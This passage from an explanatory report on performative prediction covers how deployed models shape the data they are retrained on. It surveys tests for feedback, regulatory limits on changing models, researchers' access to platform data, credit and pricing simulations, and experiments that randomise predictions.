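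*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that distinguishes feedback from external drift by assigning predictions deliberately. The test divides the range of a feature into blocks, gives every case in a block the same prediction, and swaps the predictions after a fixed number of cases. In lending, the bank might approve everyone in one income band and reject everyone in the next, then reverse the rule. If applications from a band increase whenever the bank approves it, the bank's predictions are the likely cause.

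In simulations, a longer interval between swaps made the test more sensitive, because feedback had more time to build up. But the test detected feedback much less often when sudden external shifts came more frequently than the swaps. The interval therefore has to be long enough for people to respond but shorter than the usual gap between external shifts. If borrowers take years to adapt and interest rates change every few months, there may be no suitable interval. The test also gave false alarms in up to 20% of runs without feedback. It requires some deliberately wrong predictions, which a lender might find hard to justify.

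The researchers also ran the test alongside an ordinary classifier that caused feedback of its own. Detection worsened as the classifier handled more of the cases, because it quickly brought the simulated population to a stable state and left no further movement to detect. Similarly, applicants to a bank that has used the same model for a decade may have finished adapting long ago, in which case a record that begins today would show only external drift.

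### Modelling both kinds of change together

Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, built external drift into the framework. In their version, the data in period t come from

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t)D(θ) + α_t P_t

P_t is a distribution that changes for reasons unrelated to the model, and α_t is its share of the data. For example, α_t could be the fraction of applicants who ignore the model. If α_t is 0, this is the original framework, and if α_t is 1, all change is external.

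As P_t changes, so do the stable model and the optimum. Lee and Zrnic therefore measure how well retraining keeps up. For each period, they subtract the performative risk of that period's stable model from that of the deployed model, and they call the sum of these differences the regret. They prove that the regret of repeated retraining is at most a constant plus a multiple of the total distance the stable model moves. Retraining can thus follow slow drift closely, but the guarantee weakens when the drift is fast and erratic.

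A steady external component helps retraining converge. Retraining multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most (1 − α_t)c, where α_t is the external share of the data and c is larger when feedback is stronger. If c is 1.2, convergence isn't guaranteed without an external component, but when 30% of the data come from a fixed external source, the factor is 0.84 and retraining converges. In a simulation Lee and Zrnic based on the credit records of 30,000 people, a larger external share reduced regret when they kept the external component fixed and increased it when they redrew that component at random in every period.

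The proofs need much the same conditions as the original convergence result of Perdomo and colleagues, but the formula adds two restrictions that matter more for an experiment. D(θ) never changes, so a recession can't alter how applicants respond to a given model. The formula also has no term for the previous distribution, so applicants respond immediately. The framework therefore can't represent a bank whose applicants adapt slowly while the economy changes, which is when drift has time to accumulate.

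Lee and Zrnic also take α_t and P_t as given and don't estimate them from data. A bank with records from a single model could set α_t to 1 and attribute everything it observed to P_t. The formula does show what would help, though. If the bank deploys two models at the same time to separate, comparable groups, and both groups experience the same drift, P_t cancels when it subtracts one set of data from the other:

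D_t(θ₁) − D_t(θ₂) = (1 − α_t)[D(θ₁) − D(θ₂)]

The subtraction removes the drift and leaves the difference in response, which shrinks as more applicants ignore the model. Lee and Zrnic use a similar comparison in an algorithm that tracks the optimum, and they suggest splitting the population in half to make it. The comparison doesn't shorten the experiment, since both halves still need time to adapt.

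### When the model changes faster than people do

The discussion so far assumes that the bank is willing to leave a model unchanged, but many online platforms retrain continuously. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) describes the choice a deployer faces with each new data point. The deployer can release an updated model at once, which shifts the data again, or keep the old model and collect more data under the same conditions.

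With slow adaptation, frequent updates mix the responses to many models. If the bank deploys a new model every month and the data follow geometric decay, then

Q(t) = (1 − λ)[D(θ_t) + λD(θ_{t−1}) + λ²D(θ_{t−2}) + …]

With λ = 0.9, the current model accounts for 10% of the distribution, and models from at least a year ago account for 28%. An analyst who matched each month's data to that month's model would see only a tenth of the model's eventual effect.

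Under geometric decay, people still respond to particular models, only late. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that people who face constant retraining have reason to respond to the retraining itself. Suppose an email provider retrains its spam filter every few hours, while spammers revise their messages once a week. A spammer gains little by evading the current filter, because the provider will soon replace it. The spammer does better to write messages that still get through after the filter has adjusted to them. The paper also cites a study of ride-hailing drivers who logged off together to create an apparent shortage, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and then logged back on.

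They show the consequence in a regression with one feature. In convenient units, the true slope between feature and outcome is 1, and everyone can raise their feature by up to 2 units to get a higher prediction. If the deployer keeps its model fixed, people raise the feature by the full 2 units. If the deployer retrains after every change, a larger shift makes the feature less informative, so the new model gives it less weight. After a shift of m units the weight is 1/(1 + m²), so a person's prediction rises by m/(1 + m²). This rise is largest when m is 1, so people stop at 1 unit and the model settles at a weight of ½.

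If the deployer then kept this model without retraining it, people would raise the feature by 2 units. The data depend on the retraining schedule as well as on θ, so there is no single D(θ) for an experiment to record. A bank that froze its model for 22 months to measure the response would learn how applicants respond to a frozen model, but they might behave differently once the bank resumed monthly updates.

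The deployer may also prefer not to slow down. In this example, its avoidable error is 0.25 with fast retraining and 0.40 with the best fixed model, and the predictions people receive also rise more, by 0.5 rather than 0.4. These numbers depend on the regression having no intercept, because an intercept could absorb a shift that everyone makes and leave the weight unchanged. But Zrnic and colleagues prove that the deployer and the people also do at least as well under fast retraining in a logistic regression where only people with the unfavourable outcome change their features.

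Their results on where the process ends up apply when one side adapts much faster than the other. If a bank updates its model once a year and applicants take about a year to adjust, neither side is much faster, and the bank's data could reflect both the current model and what applicants expect the next one to reward.

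## Why deployers rarely vary a model for research

Deployment lock-in can occur even when a deployer regularly replaces its model. In their ICLR Blogposts article, Sanguino Bautiste and co-authors write that a deployed model is "typically fixed", but also that organisations often prefer simple repeated retraining. Both can be true if everyone faces the same model at any one time. A bank that retrains every year has used ten models after a decade, but it chose each one to fit the latest data, so consecutive models probably differ little. It also used them in different years, so external drift distorts any comparison between them. Retraining also reduces the demand for a proper experiment, because a deployer can keep adjusting to new data without learning how people respond to its models.

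### Cost and dependence on the score

Running several models at once costs money because some of them will be worse than the current one. Suppose the bank makes 10,000 loans in each of twelve towns, and in one town a poor model raises the default rate by one percentage point. That is 100 extra defaults. If each costs the bank $5,000, the model costs it $500,000 in that town.

The bank also sets its approval cut-off, interest rates and reserves for bad loans on the assumption that a score of 30% means the same risk everywhere. With twelve models, it would have to check that assumption for each one, and its staff would have to explain twelve different rules to rejected applicants.

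These costs explain the lack of twelve-model experiments better than the lack of two-model ones. Lenders sometimes give a "challenger" model a share of applications to see whether it beats the current one, and the test can pay for itself if the challenger wins. But when applicants under both models live in the same towns and hear the same advice, researchers can learn little from the test about strategic adaptation. The bank also has no commercial reason to continue the test once it can pick a winner, which may be long before people have finished adapting.

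### Legal limits on changing a model

Medical devices are the clearest case of the law slowing changes to a model. Under US rules, a manufacturer generally needs a new marketing submission for each significant modification to a device already on the market. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* describes the main way to avoid these new submissions, the predetermined change control plan. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

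The current version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without further submissions. For example, the maker of a model that predicts hospital readmission might plan to retrain it every year and release each new version only if it passes certain tests.

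The FDA intends these plans for "iterative improvement", in which each version replaces a worse one, so they are poorly suited to an experiment that gives some hospitals a version the maker expects to be worse. US law has separate rules for clinical studies of investigational devices, so it restricts such an experiment but doesn't forbid it.

A plan can also have the test-set problem described at the start of this report. If the maker validates a retrained model on records from hospitals that used the old one, the new model could pass every test in the plan and still perform differently once doctors act on its predictions.

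The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring of individuals, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The requirements therefore can't explain why European lenders haven't run the experiment so far, though they could affect whether lenders run it in future.

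Once the requirements of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) apply, a provider will have to repeat its conformity assessment, the check that a system meets them, after any "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance don't count as substantial modifications, much as under a US change control plan.

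The burden on a bank may be modest. According to *Article 43* on the European Commission's website, providers of credit-scoring systems carry out the assessment themselves, without an outside body. The Commission's online text of that article does not yet include the July amendments. A bank that described all twelve models in its first assessment could probably switch among them without a second assessment. But it is still uncertain what counts as a substantial modification. In June, the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on this, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

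The transitional rules give lenders a stronger reason not to redesign old models. The high-risk requirements will cover a system already in use before the application date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private bank that deploys a credit model in November 2027 can therefore keep it outside those requirements indefinitely, but a major redesign in 2028 would bring it under them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

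Article 15 of the Act also deals with feedback directly. It requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations. This covers only part of performativity. The rule could apply if a bank's high interest rate causes a default and the system then learns from that default, but it doesn't apply if the model is frozen, even though the rate can cause the same default. Providers don't explicitly have to measure a feedback loop, though it is hard to see how they could otherwise know that they had reduced the risk as far as possible.

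Article 60 of the Act lets providers test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before release. The national market surveillance authority must approve the plan, although in most cases 30 days without an answer count as approval. The Act's general exemption for research doesn't cover these tests. A separate article covers participants' informed consent, and people who know they are in a test may not respond as ordinary applicants would.

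The time limit is a bigger obstacle. A test can last six months, with one six-month extension. If 10% of the remaining response appears each month, as in the example with λ = 0.9, the bank would see 47% of the full response after six months and 72% after twelve. It would also have to follow borrowers long after the test to learn who defaulted.

### Is the experiment unethical?

Sanguino Bautiste and co-authors write that deploying several models on different populations "solely to collect data for estimation" would be "highly unethical". They don't explain why, but they seem to assume that the experiment would treat similar people differently, making some of them worse off, and would produce nothing but data.

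Unequal treatment is already common in lending. Two people with the same credit record may pay 9% at one bank and 12% at another, or different rates at the same bank before and after an update. Few people would call either difference unethical in itself. Random assignment at least gives every town the same chance of getting the better model. However, it could give the worse model to the towns where most members of an ethnic minority live. The bank can reduce that risk by pairing similar towns before it randomises.

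It is harder to say whether the experiment makes anyone worse off. Doctors face the same question in clinical trials, and the usual answer is that they may assign treatments at random if experts don't know which is better, a condition medical ethicists call equipoise. A bank with two promising new models could be in the same position, since it doesn't know how applicants will respond to either. If it instead uses one of them for everybody, it still subjects people to an untested model, and without a comparison group it may never find out whether the model hurt them.

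But equipoise has to concern what is good for the borrowers, and the bank is often uncertain about something else. It might not know which of two models predicts better but still know which one charges weak applicants more. In the first section's loan table, the performative optimum has the lowest loss, but 77% of the weak applicants default under it, compared with 75% under the stable model. A higher rate leaves borrowers worse off even if it doesn't change their chance of default, because they pay more for the same loan. The analogy with clinical trials works better for a school that doesn't know whether flagging a pupil as likely to drop out will bring useful help or only lower teachers' expectations.

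A bank can avoid this problem by randomising only in borrowers' favour. In the earlier example, 10,000 borrowers had a score of 30%, and the high interest rate caused half of their defaults in world A and none in world B. The bank could offer the low rate to 200 such applicants chosen at random. About 30 would default in world A and about 60 in world B, and chance would typically move either number by only five to seven. The bank would bear the cost. But this experiment would measure only the effect of a lower rate on one group of borrowers, not how applicants would adapt to a different model.

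Whether the experiment would produce anything besides data depends on which models the bank tries. If it compares two promising models and adopts the better one, later borrowers may benefit, as later patients do from a clinical trial. But for the twelve deployments needed to estimate a linear response, the bank would choose models because their weights vary in independent directions, and it would expect some of them to be bad. Lin and Zrnic's guarantee requires models drawn at random, and the test by Gower-Winter and colleagues requires some deliberately wrong predictions. Equipoise can't justify any of these choices. The objection is therefore strong against an attempt to record a whole distribution map, but much weaker against a comparison of two plausible models.

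Even then, equipoise isn't enough. Clinical trials normally also need informed consent and independent review, and a bank that simply randomised its customers would have neither. Banks don't ask for consent when they deploy a model in the ordinary way either, but that may be a reason to hold ordinary deployments to a higher standard rather than to relax the standard for experiments. Strategic adaptation adds a possible harm that drug trials don't usually have, since applicants might spend a year rearranging their finances to suit a model that the bank then withdraws.

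Sanguino Bautiste and co-authors recommend that researchers focus on outcome performativity. They think the ethical problems there are much smaller because decision rules already in use often produce the necessary data. This is true only where those rules provide coverage, for example through a sharp cut-off.

### Experiments that outsiders can't see

Some deployers may run relevant experiments and not publish them. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that institutions usually keep their models private and show people only the predictions. Publishing a model would make it easier to game and to copy. Publishing an experiment could be worse for a bank. If the bank found that it was in world A, it would have evidence that its interest rates had caused 1,500 defaults, which regulators and the borrowers' lawyers could use against it. Competitors could also use the results without paying for the experiment.

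Large online platforms are the main exception, since they often replace their ranking and recommendation models and run many experiments on their users. The obstacle for outside researchers is getting access to the data and results, which has become harder in some ways. X withdrew its free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

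Meta recently agreed, subject to court approval, to set default time limits and restrict late-night use for teenagers in the United States. This would change a system that millions of people use, but Boutopoulou says it is unclear who outside the company will be able to establish whether it works. She is the lead author of a UK taskforce report on access to social media data. *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) summarises the report's conclusion that researchers still face significant barriers.

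The European Union has tried to restore access by law. Article 40(4) of its Digital Services Act lets "vetted researchers" request data that a platform doesn't publish. The rule covers only platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, so it doesn't help researchers who study banks or hospitals. Bruns (2026) puts the number of designated services at about 25 in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, his notes on a September keynote by Katrin Weller. The EU recently added ChatGPT, which it classed as a search engine.

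*Regulating pressing systemic risks* describes how a researcher applies to a national regulator, which examines the application and, if satisfied, sends a request to the platform. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator responsible for TikTok among other platforms, sets out its conditions in *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). The data must be necessary and proportionate for research on systemic risks in the EU, and the researcher may use them only for that research. Systemic risks include harm to minors, elections and fundamental rights. A study of how a recommendation model changes what teenagers watch could qualify, but a study of whether a shopping site's sales forecasts affect its sales probably wouldn't.

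The system had delivered little by late 2026. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes one team's request for TikTok data, made on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. Two of the team had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, but after about 80 working days the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of seven counts. Among other things, the team had not proved its vetted status or said enough about its independence from commercial interests. One rejection is weak evidence about applications in general, and these faults look correctable.

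Progress elsewhere was also slow. On 19 May 2026, almost seven months after the portal opened, the Commission and national regulators met the platforms to help launch the first requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). No total for approved requests appears to be public as of December 2026.

The European Commission's *DSA data access for researchers* (2025) describes a large public database that researchers can use without vetting and that tracks platforms' content moderation almost in real time. The database might show that a platform suddenly began to remove more posts of some kind, but not which ranking model each user faced.

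Even a successful request under Article 40(4) gives the researcher only data, not the power to make the platform change its model or assign users to different versions. The most useful request might be for the records of an experiment the platform has already run, since those would include random assignment. The researcher would have to know that the experiment took place and show that its data bear on a systemic risk. The platforms' data catalogues may help researchers find out about experiments, if platforms list them there. Outsiders who want to choose the variation themselves have to work without the platform, for example with a browser extension that changes what consenting users see.

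## Simulations built on real datasets

Most researchers who study performative prediction have no deployed model to vary, so they simulate the deployment. They usually use semi-synthetic data, which combines a real dataset with an invented rule for how the data change in response to a model. They can then generate the data that would result from deploying any model under that rule.

According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, the most commonly used dataset is GiveMeSomeCredit, from a 2011 competition on the data-science website Kaggle. It describes the income and credit history of 250,000 people and is used to predict whether someone will default within two years. It contains no information about how they would respond to a new model, so researchers have to simulate their responses.

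### The standard credit simulation

In the founding paper, Perdomo and colleagues set the pattern for later simulations. They selected 18,357 records so that 45% of the borrowers had defaulted, and rescaled ten features to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the simulation, applicants could change three of these features: the share of their available credit that they used, their number of open credit lines and their number of real-estate loans. The other features, such as age, stayed fixed.

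The simulated bank uses logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of default. Applicants want a low sum, but changing a feature costs them effort. For a single feature with value x and weight θ, the applicant chooses the new value x′ that maximises

−θx′ − (x′ − x)² / (2ε)

Here −θx′ is the benefit of a better score, and (x′ − x)² / (2ε) is the cost of the change. A larger ε makes change cheaper. The best choice is

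x′ = x − εθ

Suppose the feature is credit use, its weight is 0.5 and ε is 1. An applicant one standard deviation above the average has x = 1 and moves to 0.5, for a benefit of 0.25 and a cost of 0.125. Moving to 0 would raise both the benefit and the cost to 0.5, leaving no net gain. If the other features are average and the model has no constant term, the move to 0.5 lowers the predicted chance of default from 62% to 56%. The recorded outcome, or label, doesn't change, so an applicant who was going to default still does.

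Because the label is fixed, the simulation includes strategic adaptation but not outcome performativity. It therefore leaves out the effect of a high interest rate on default, the example that opens the founding paper. It also assumes that paying down a credit card never makes a borrower less likely to default.

The formula also makes every applicant move by the same amount, whether they are certain of approval or close to the cut-off. As in the earlier regression example, a constant term that the bank could adjust freely would absorb this uniform shift. The founding paper's formula penalises every coefficient, which prevents the model from cancelling the shift completely. The stability of retraining in this simulation therefore depends partly on this technical choice, which is unrelated to how applicants behave.

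### Other invented responses

A formula such as x − εθ can produce impossible records, such as an applicant with a negative number of credit lines. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this with a rule called resample-if-rejected. The model rejects each applicant with a probability that rises with their predicted risk. Rejected applicants replace their changeable features with those of a randomly chosen applicant but keep their own label. They do this only once, and their new score may be worse than the old one. Every value comes from a real applicant, but the combination may be unrealistic. For example, an applicant with a very low income can end up with three mortgages.

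*Performative Risk Control* (2025) uses the same Kaggle data with a different rule. Applicants can lower their predicted risk by a fixed amount, but only if that brings them within the cut-off. If the cut-off is 40% and the amount is ten points, an applicant at 45% moves to 35%, and one at 55% does nothing.

A few simulations also change the outcome. Valdrighi and colleagues start with credit scores from the American scoring company FICO and update them after each deployment. In one setting, a borrower with a 90% chance of repaying and a model output of 0.8 gains 48 points, while a borrower with a 30% chance and the same output loses 24. The simulation then draws new outcomes for everyone.

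Purely synthetic maps use no real records. In a pricing example from Izzo and co-authors, the model is a price, and demand follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) whose average falls by ε for each extra dollar. The table compares what four of these rules assume.

| Response rule | What people know | What determines the change | True outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic cost | Every weight in the model | The benefit of a better score against the effort | Stays the same |
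| Resample-if-rejected | Only that the bank rejected them | The features of a random applicant | Stays the same |
| Credit-score update | Nothing | The chance of repaying and the model's output | Drawn again |
| Gaussian pricing | The price | A fixed fall in average demand per dollar | Demand is the outcome, and it changes |

All four rules let the population respond fully before the next retraining, so none of them represents the years that real borrowers may need to do so.

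The quadratic rule's assumption about what people know is especially strong. Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* that people rarely see the model that decides their case. A bank might publish a simplified model and use a different one internally. If it published a weight of 0.2 for credit use but applied a weight of 0.5, the applicant in the example would move by 0.2 instead of 0.5. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues also prove that a bank can reduce its own loss by choosing the two models separately. A real experiment would therefore have to record each model and what the bank told applicants about it.

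### When repeated retraining converges

The main use of the credit simulation has been to test whether retraining settles down. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

- ε is the sensitivity of the population, the most that the data distribution can move per unit of change in the model's coefficients. In the credit simulation, the ε in the cost formula plays this role.
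- γ measures how strongly the loss curves upward around its lowest point. If γ is large, a change in the data moves the lowest point only slightly.
- β is the most that the slope of the loss can change per unit of change in the model or the data.

The condition comes from comparing two models whose coefficients are a distance d apart. The data that result from deploying them differ by at most εd, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd. Since the loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most βεd/γ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold. If it is above 1, the distance may grow.

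In the credit simulation, γ is the strength of the penalty on large coefficients, 1,000/18,357 or about 0.054. β is at least 2, so the theorem requires ε to be below about 0.027. Only one of the values that the researchers tried, 0.01, was low enough. At that value, a weight of 0.5 leads applicants to change a feature by only 0.005 standard deviations. A stronger penalty would raise the limit on ε, but never as high as 1, because β can't be smaller than γ. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the worked example above, where ε = 1, whatever penalty the bank sets.

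Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. The researchers also tried repeated gradient descent, in which the bank takes one small step towards a better fit each round instead of fitting the best model. None of the tested values of ε met this method's stricter condition for guaranteed convergence, but the method still converged when ε was small. So failing the condition doesn't mean that retraining will be unstable. The proof shows only that for any ε at or above γ/β, retraining fails for some combination of loss and response.

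Mofakhami and colleagues extended the convergence guarantee to neural networks, whose losses lack the bowl shape that the original theorem requires. In their simulation, the chance of rejection is the model's prediction plus a constant δ, and their guarantee requires δ to be above about 0.67. They ran a small network on GiveMeSomeCredit with δ at 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and it converged at 0.7 and 0.9, as the theory predicts. But when δ is 0.9, the model rejects even the safest applicants at least 90% of the time, so its predictions have little influence on who changes their features. Like the original condition, this one guarantees convergence only where the choice of model has little effect on the data.

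*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) used the same rule with δ at 0.55 and found that training on data from several past rounds reduced oscillation. Performative risk was sometimes higher in the intermediate rounds, but every version ended near the same stable model. The results are averages over 500 runs of up to 50 rounds each. The runs differ only in the random draws that determine which applicants change and whom they copy, so averaging makes the estimates for this rule more precise but doesn't test whether the rule is right.

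### A stable price at which nobody buys

Sanguino Bautiste and co-authors published a software library, PerformativeGym, with their ICLR Blogposts article to make it easy for others to run such tests. A copy of the library's documentation on the software index Ecosyste.ms, titled *performativeGYM*, lists six example scenarios, one using GiveMeSomeCredit and five that are synthetic.

The article's main example is the pricing map, and invented numbers show how badly retraining can go. Suppose a shop can charge between $5 and $15. It currently charges $10 and sells 40 units, and each extra dollar reduces sales by ten units. The shop retrains by finding the price that would earn the most if demand stayed at its latest level.

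With 40 sales, the highest price looks best, so the shop charges $15. The model's formula then gives an average demand of −10, which makes no sense for a real shop. The best response to negative demand is the lowest price, so the shop drops to $5 and sells 90 units. It then returns to $15 and keeps alternating between the two prices. The loss is linear in the price, so γ is zero and no positive ε can satisfy the condition.

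With repeated gradient descent, the shop raises its price in small steps until it reaches $14, where demand is zero. This price is stable because, with no customers, no other price appears to earn more. The performative optimum is $7, where the shop sells 70 units and earns $490. It earns $400 at the original price and nothing at the stable one.

The article's own runs showed the same pattern. Full retraining didn't converge, and gradient descent reached the stable price. Performative gradient descent, which also accounts for how demand responds to the price, reached the optimum. With 100 products, one version of this method still reached the optimum, but another fell short, probably because its estimates were too noisy. The successful version uses the exact formula for how each data point moves. A real shop would have to estimate that formula, which would introduce the errors from a wrongly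 specified map described in an earlier section.

The researchers also trained a two-layer neural network on GiveMeSomeCredit with the quadratic-cost response, a combination that the original theorem doesn't cover. Repeated gradient descent still reached a stable point. Performative gradient descent reached a point where small changes to the model no longer reduced the performative risk, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it was the optimum. These results are evidence that the algorithms can work beyond the cases the proofs cover. The article presents them under the heading "real-world experiments", although the records are real and the response to the model is simulated.

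### How much the researcher decides

A simulation can refute a general claim about an algorithm. The pricing example shows that retraining can cycle forever and that a stable model can be far worse than the optimum, whether or not real customers behave as they do in the example. A successful run is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the algorithm works when people respond as the researcher specified.

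The strength of that response, ε, is as arbitrary as its form. Perdomo and colleagues used values from 0.01 to at least 80. At 80, a weight of 0.1 on a feature makes every applicant change that feature by eight standard deviations, and few people could change their number of mortgages that much. Real borrowers presumably fall between no response and this one, but the GiveMeSomeCredit data doesn't show where. The simulation also can't show how long borrowers take to respond, because the researcher decides how long each round lasts.

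The real records preserve the uneven distributions and correlations of financial data, which can cause problems for an algorithm that works on normally distributed data. But the simulations treat these records as people's features before any adaptation. By 2011 lenders had used credit scores for decades, so the borrowers had probably already adapted to earlier models.

Some researchers estimate part of the simulation from data. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) uses a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to estimate each borrower's chance of default before applying an invented shift. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) uses the records of 10,391 students, which include whether each student was assigned to an educational intervention. It trains a simulator on 2,000 of them and generates 100,000 artificial student profiles from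 another 7,891. Such a simulator can reflect patterns in real outcomes, but its artificial students don't respond to an actual deployment.

### Cheap samples and costly ones

Kehrenberg and colleagues complain that many papers leave it unclear whether a method is meant for simulated data, which are easy to generate, or for data from real deployments, which are hard to collect. The minimal example in PerformativeGym's documentation runs 30 rounds of retraining, each with 10,000 simulated data points. If a bank had to wait 22 months per round, as in the earlier example of slow adaptation, the same procedure would take 55 years.

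They therefore classify methods by the access to the distribution map that each one needs.

| Level | What the deployer has | Methods that can use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | A limited number of costly samples from real deployments | Bandit methods |
| 1b | Unlimited samples from a simulation whose workings are hidden | Repeated retraining |
| 2a | A formula for how each person's data change, and samples from before the change | Performative gradient descent, in the version that succeeded with 100 products |
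| 2b | A formula for the whole distribution that follows each model | Performative gradient descent, in the version that fell short |

They place repeated retraining at level 1b because it can need many rounds. This seems too strict for a bank that retrains every year anyway, since the bank has to do little extra to get each new round of data. But the number of rounds is a fair objection to using retraining as a research method, because every round would be a deployment made for the experiment.

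The survey calls for a standard dataset at each level, so that researchers can compare methods that need the same access. For levels 1b, 2a and 2b, researchers could use existing simulations with little change. A benchmark for level 1a could hide the response rule and limit each method to, for example, twelve deployments, which would favor methods that learn a lot from each one. But someone would still have to write the hidden rule, and to make it realistic they would need measurements of how people respond, which a few researchers have obtained from field experiments.

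## Experiments that randomise individual predictions

A bank can measure part of its applicants' response without deploying twelve models, by keeping its current model and changing individual scores at random. The random changes supply the coverage that one model's records usually lack. Lending to 10,000 people with randomised scores gives the bank 10,000 observations of how a person responds to a score, whereas deploying a whole model gives it one observation of how a population responds to a rule.

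Randomising individual predictions suits the study of outcome performativity. Some experiments add a little noise to each score, and others replace the score with a coin flip. One group of researchers has also randomised what real users see on a search engine, without the company's help.

### Noise in a live classifier

Engineers at a large internet company may not know who uses their model's predictions. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager, 2015) describes a classifier that estimates whether a search query has commercial intent. One of its inputs is the expected price of a click on an ad. If the team that serves ads starts fetching more ads for high-scoring queries, more advertisers compete for each click and the price rises. The classifier then gives those queries even higher scores, although the people searching haven't changed.

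In *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013) worked on a way to detect feedback loops at Google. The simplest test would be to turn the classifier off, but other systems rely on its output, and it may be unclear how they should behave without it. Wager and colleagues instead add a small random number, ν, to each prediction ŷ before publishing it, and record ν. Because ν is random, it is unrelated to trends, seasons or the query itself. If the next prediction varies with ν, the published prediction must have affected it.

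They define feedback as the difference between the model's next prediction and the one it would have made if it had never published any. In the simplest case, feedback is proportional to the published number:

ŷ(next) = ŷ(next, without feedback) + β(ŷ + ν)

Here β is the amount by which the next prediction rises for each unit added to the current one. A regression of the next prediction on ν estimates β with a standard error of

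σ / (σ_ν × √n)

where σ is the natural standard deviation of the next predictions, σ_ν is the standard deviation of the noise, and n is the number of cases. If σ is 0.5, σ_ν is 0.1 and n is 100,000, the standard error is about 0.016. A β of 0.05 would then be three standard errors from zero, which is unlikely to be chance. With 1,000 cases the standard error would be 0.16, and only strong feedback would stand out.

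The next prediction can usually be estimated well from the current one, and subtracting this expected value makes the experiment's estimate more precise. If the expected value accounts for three quarters of the natural variance, the standard error halves, as it would with four times as many cases.

Feedback can also be uneven. For example, if the ads team acts only on scores above 50%, the effect jumps at that point. Wager and colleagues allow for this by fitting a curve to the small differences that the noise causes near each score, with a jump where they expect one. But they can't detect an effect that is the same at every score. If the existence of a credit score made all borrowers more careful by the same amount, adding noise to the scores wouldn't reveal it.

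They tried the method on a classifier that a search engine was using at the time, but they simulated the feedback themselves. They took about 100,000 records from the classifier's logs, fitted the model to half of them and used the other half to simulate five periods. If a query's published score was above 50%, about half a dozen invented rules raised some of its features in the next period. These rules broke the assumption that feedback depends only on the published score, but the estimated curve still had roughly the right shape. The pilot is good evidence that the method can find feedback in realistic data, but it doesn't show whether the real classifier caused any.

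Noise also makes the published predictions worse. Chamandy and colleagues simulated a year of weekly predictions in which they estimated the feedback and subtracted it. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.7 seemed about right. With 0.1, the early predictions were about as bad as uncorrected ones, and with 1.3 they were poor from the start and became little more stable later. They also advise engineers to inject the noise secretly and never share the raw score with other teams. A bank would similarly have to hide the raw score from its loan officers, who might otherwise act on it.

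### Assigning predictions by coin flip

Adding small amounts of noise to predictions reveals only the effects of small changes. Gower-Winter and Krempl's test, published in July 2026, uses the largest change possible for a yes-or-no prediction. The organisation assigns each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by flipping a fair coin, regardless of the case's features, and later compares the two groups' outcomes. In one of their examples, a lender grants or refuses credit to firms and then records which ones become insolvent. The lender can observe insolvency in both groups, unlike default, which requires a loan.

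They compare the groups with a chi-squared test, which measures how far the counts depart from what one would expect if both groups had the same outcome rate. A value above 3.841 is significant at the usual 5% level. If the outcome rates are α₀ and α₁, their formula for the number of people needed in each group is

N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

For rates of 10% and 30%, the first bracket is 0.64 and the second is 0.08, so N is about 31. For rates of 10% and 12%, they are 0.3916 and 0.0008, so N is about 1,880. The difference between the rates is a tenth as large, but the test needs about sixty times as many people.

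These numbers are too low for planning an experiment. Gower-Winter and Krempl present them as the minimum for reliable detection, but they derive the formula by putting the expected counts into the test and setting the result equal to 3.841, the threshold for significance. By chance, about half of experiments that size would fall below the threshold. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, a researcher needs about twice as many people.

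| Outcome rates in the two groups | People per group, by the formula | People per group for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 31 | 63 |
| 15% and 30% | 60 | 122 |
| 10% and 12% | 1,880 | 3,840 |
| 0.10% and 0.12% | 211,000 | 431,000 |

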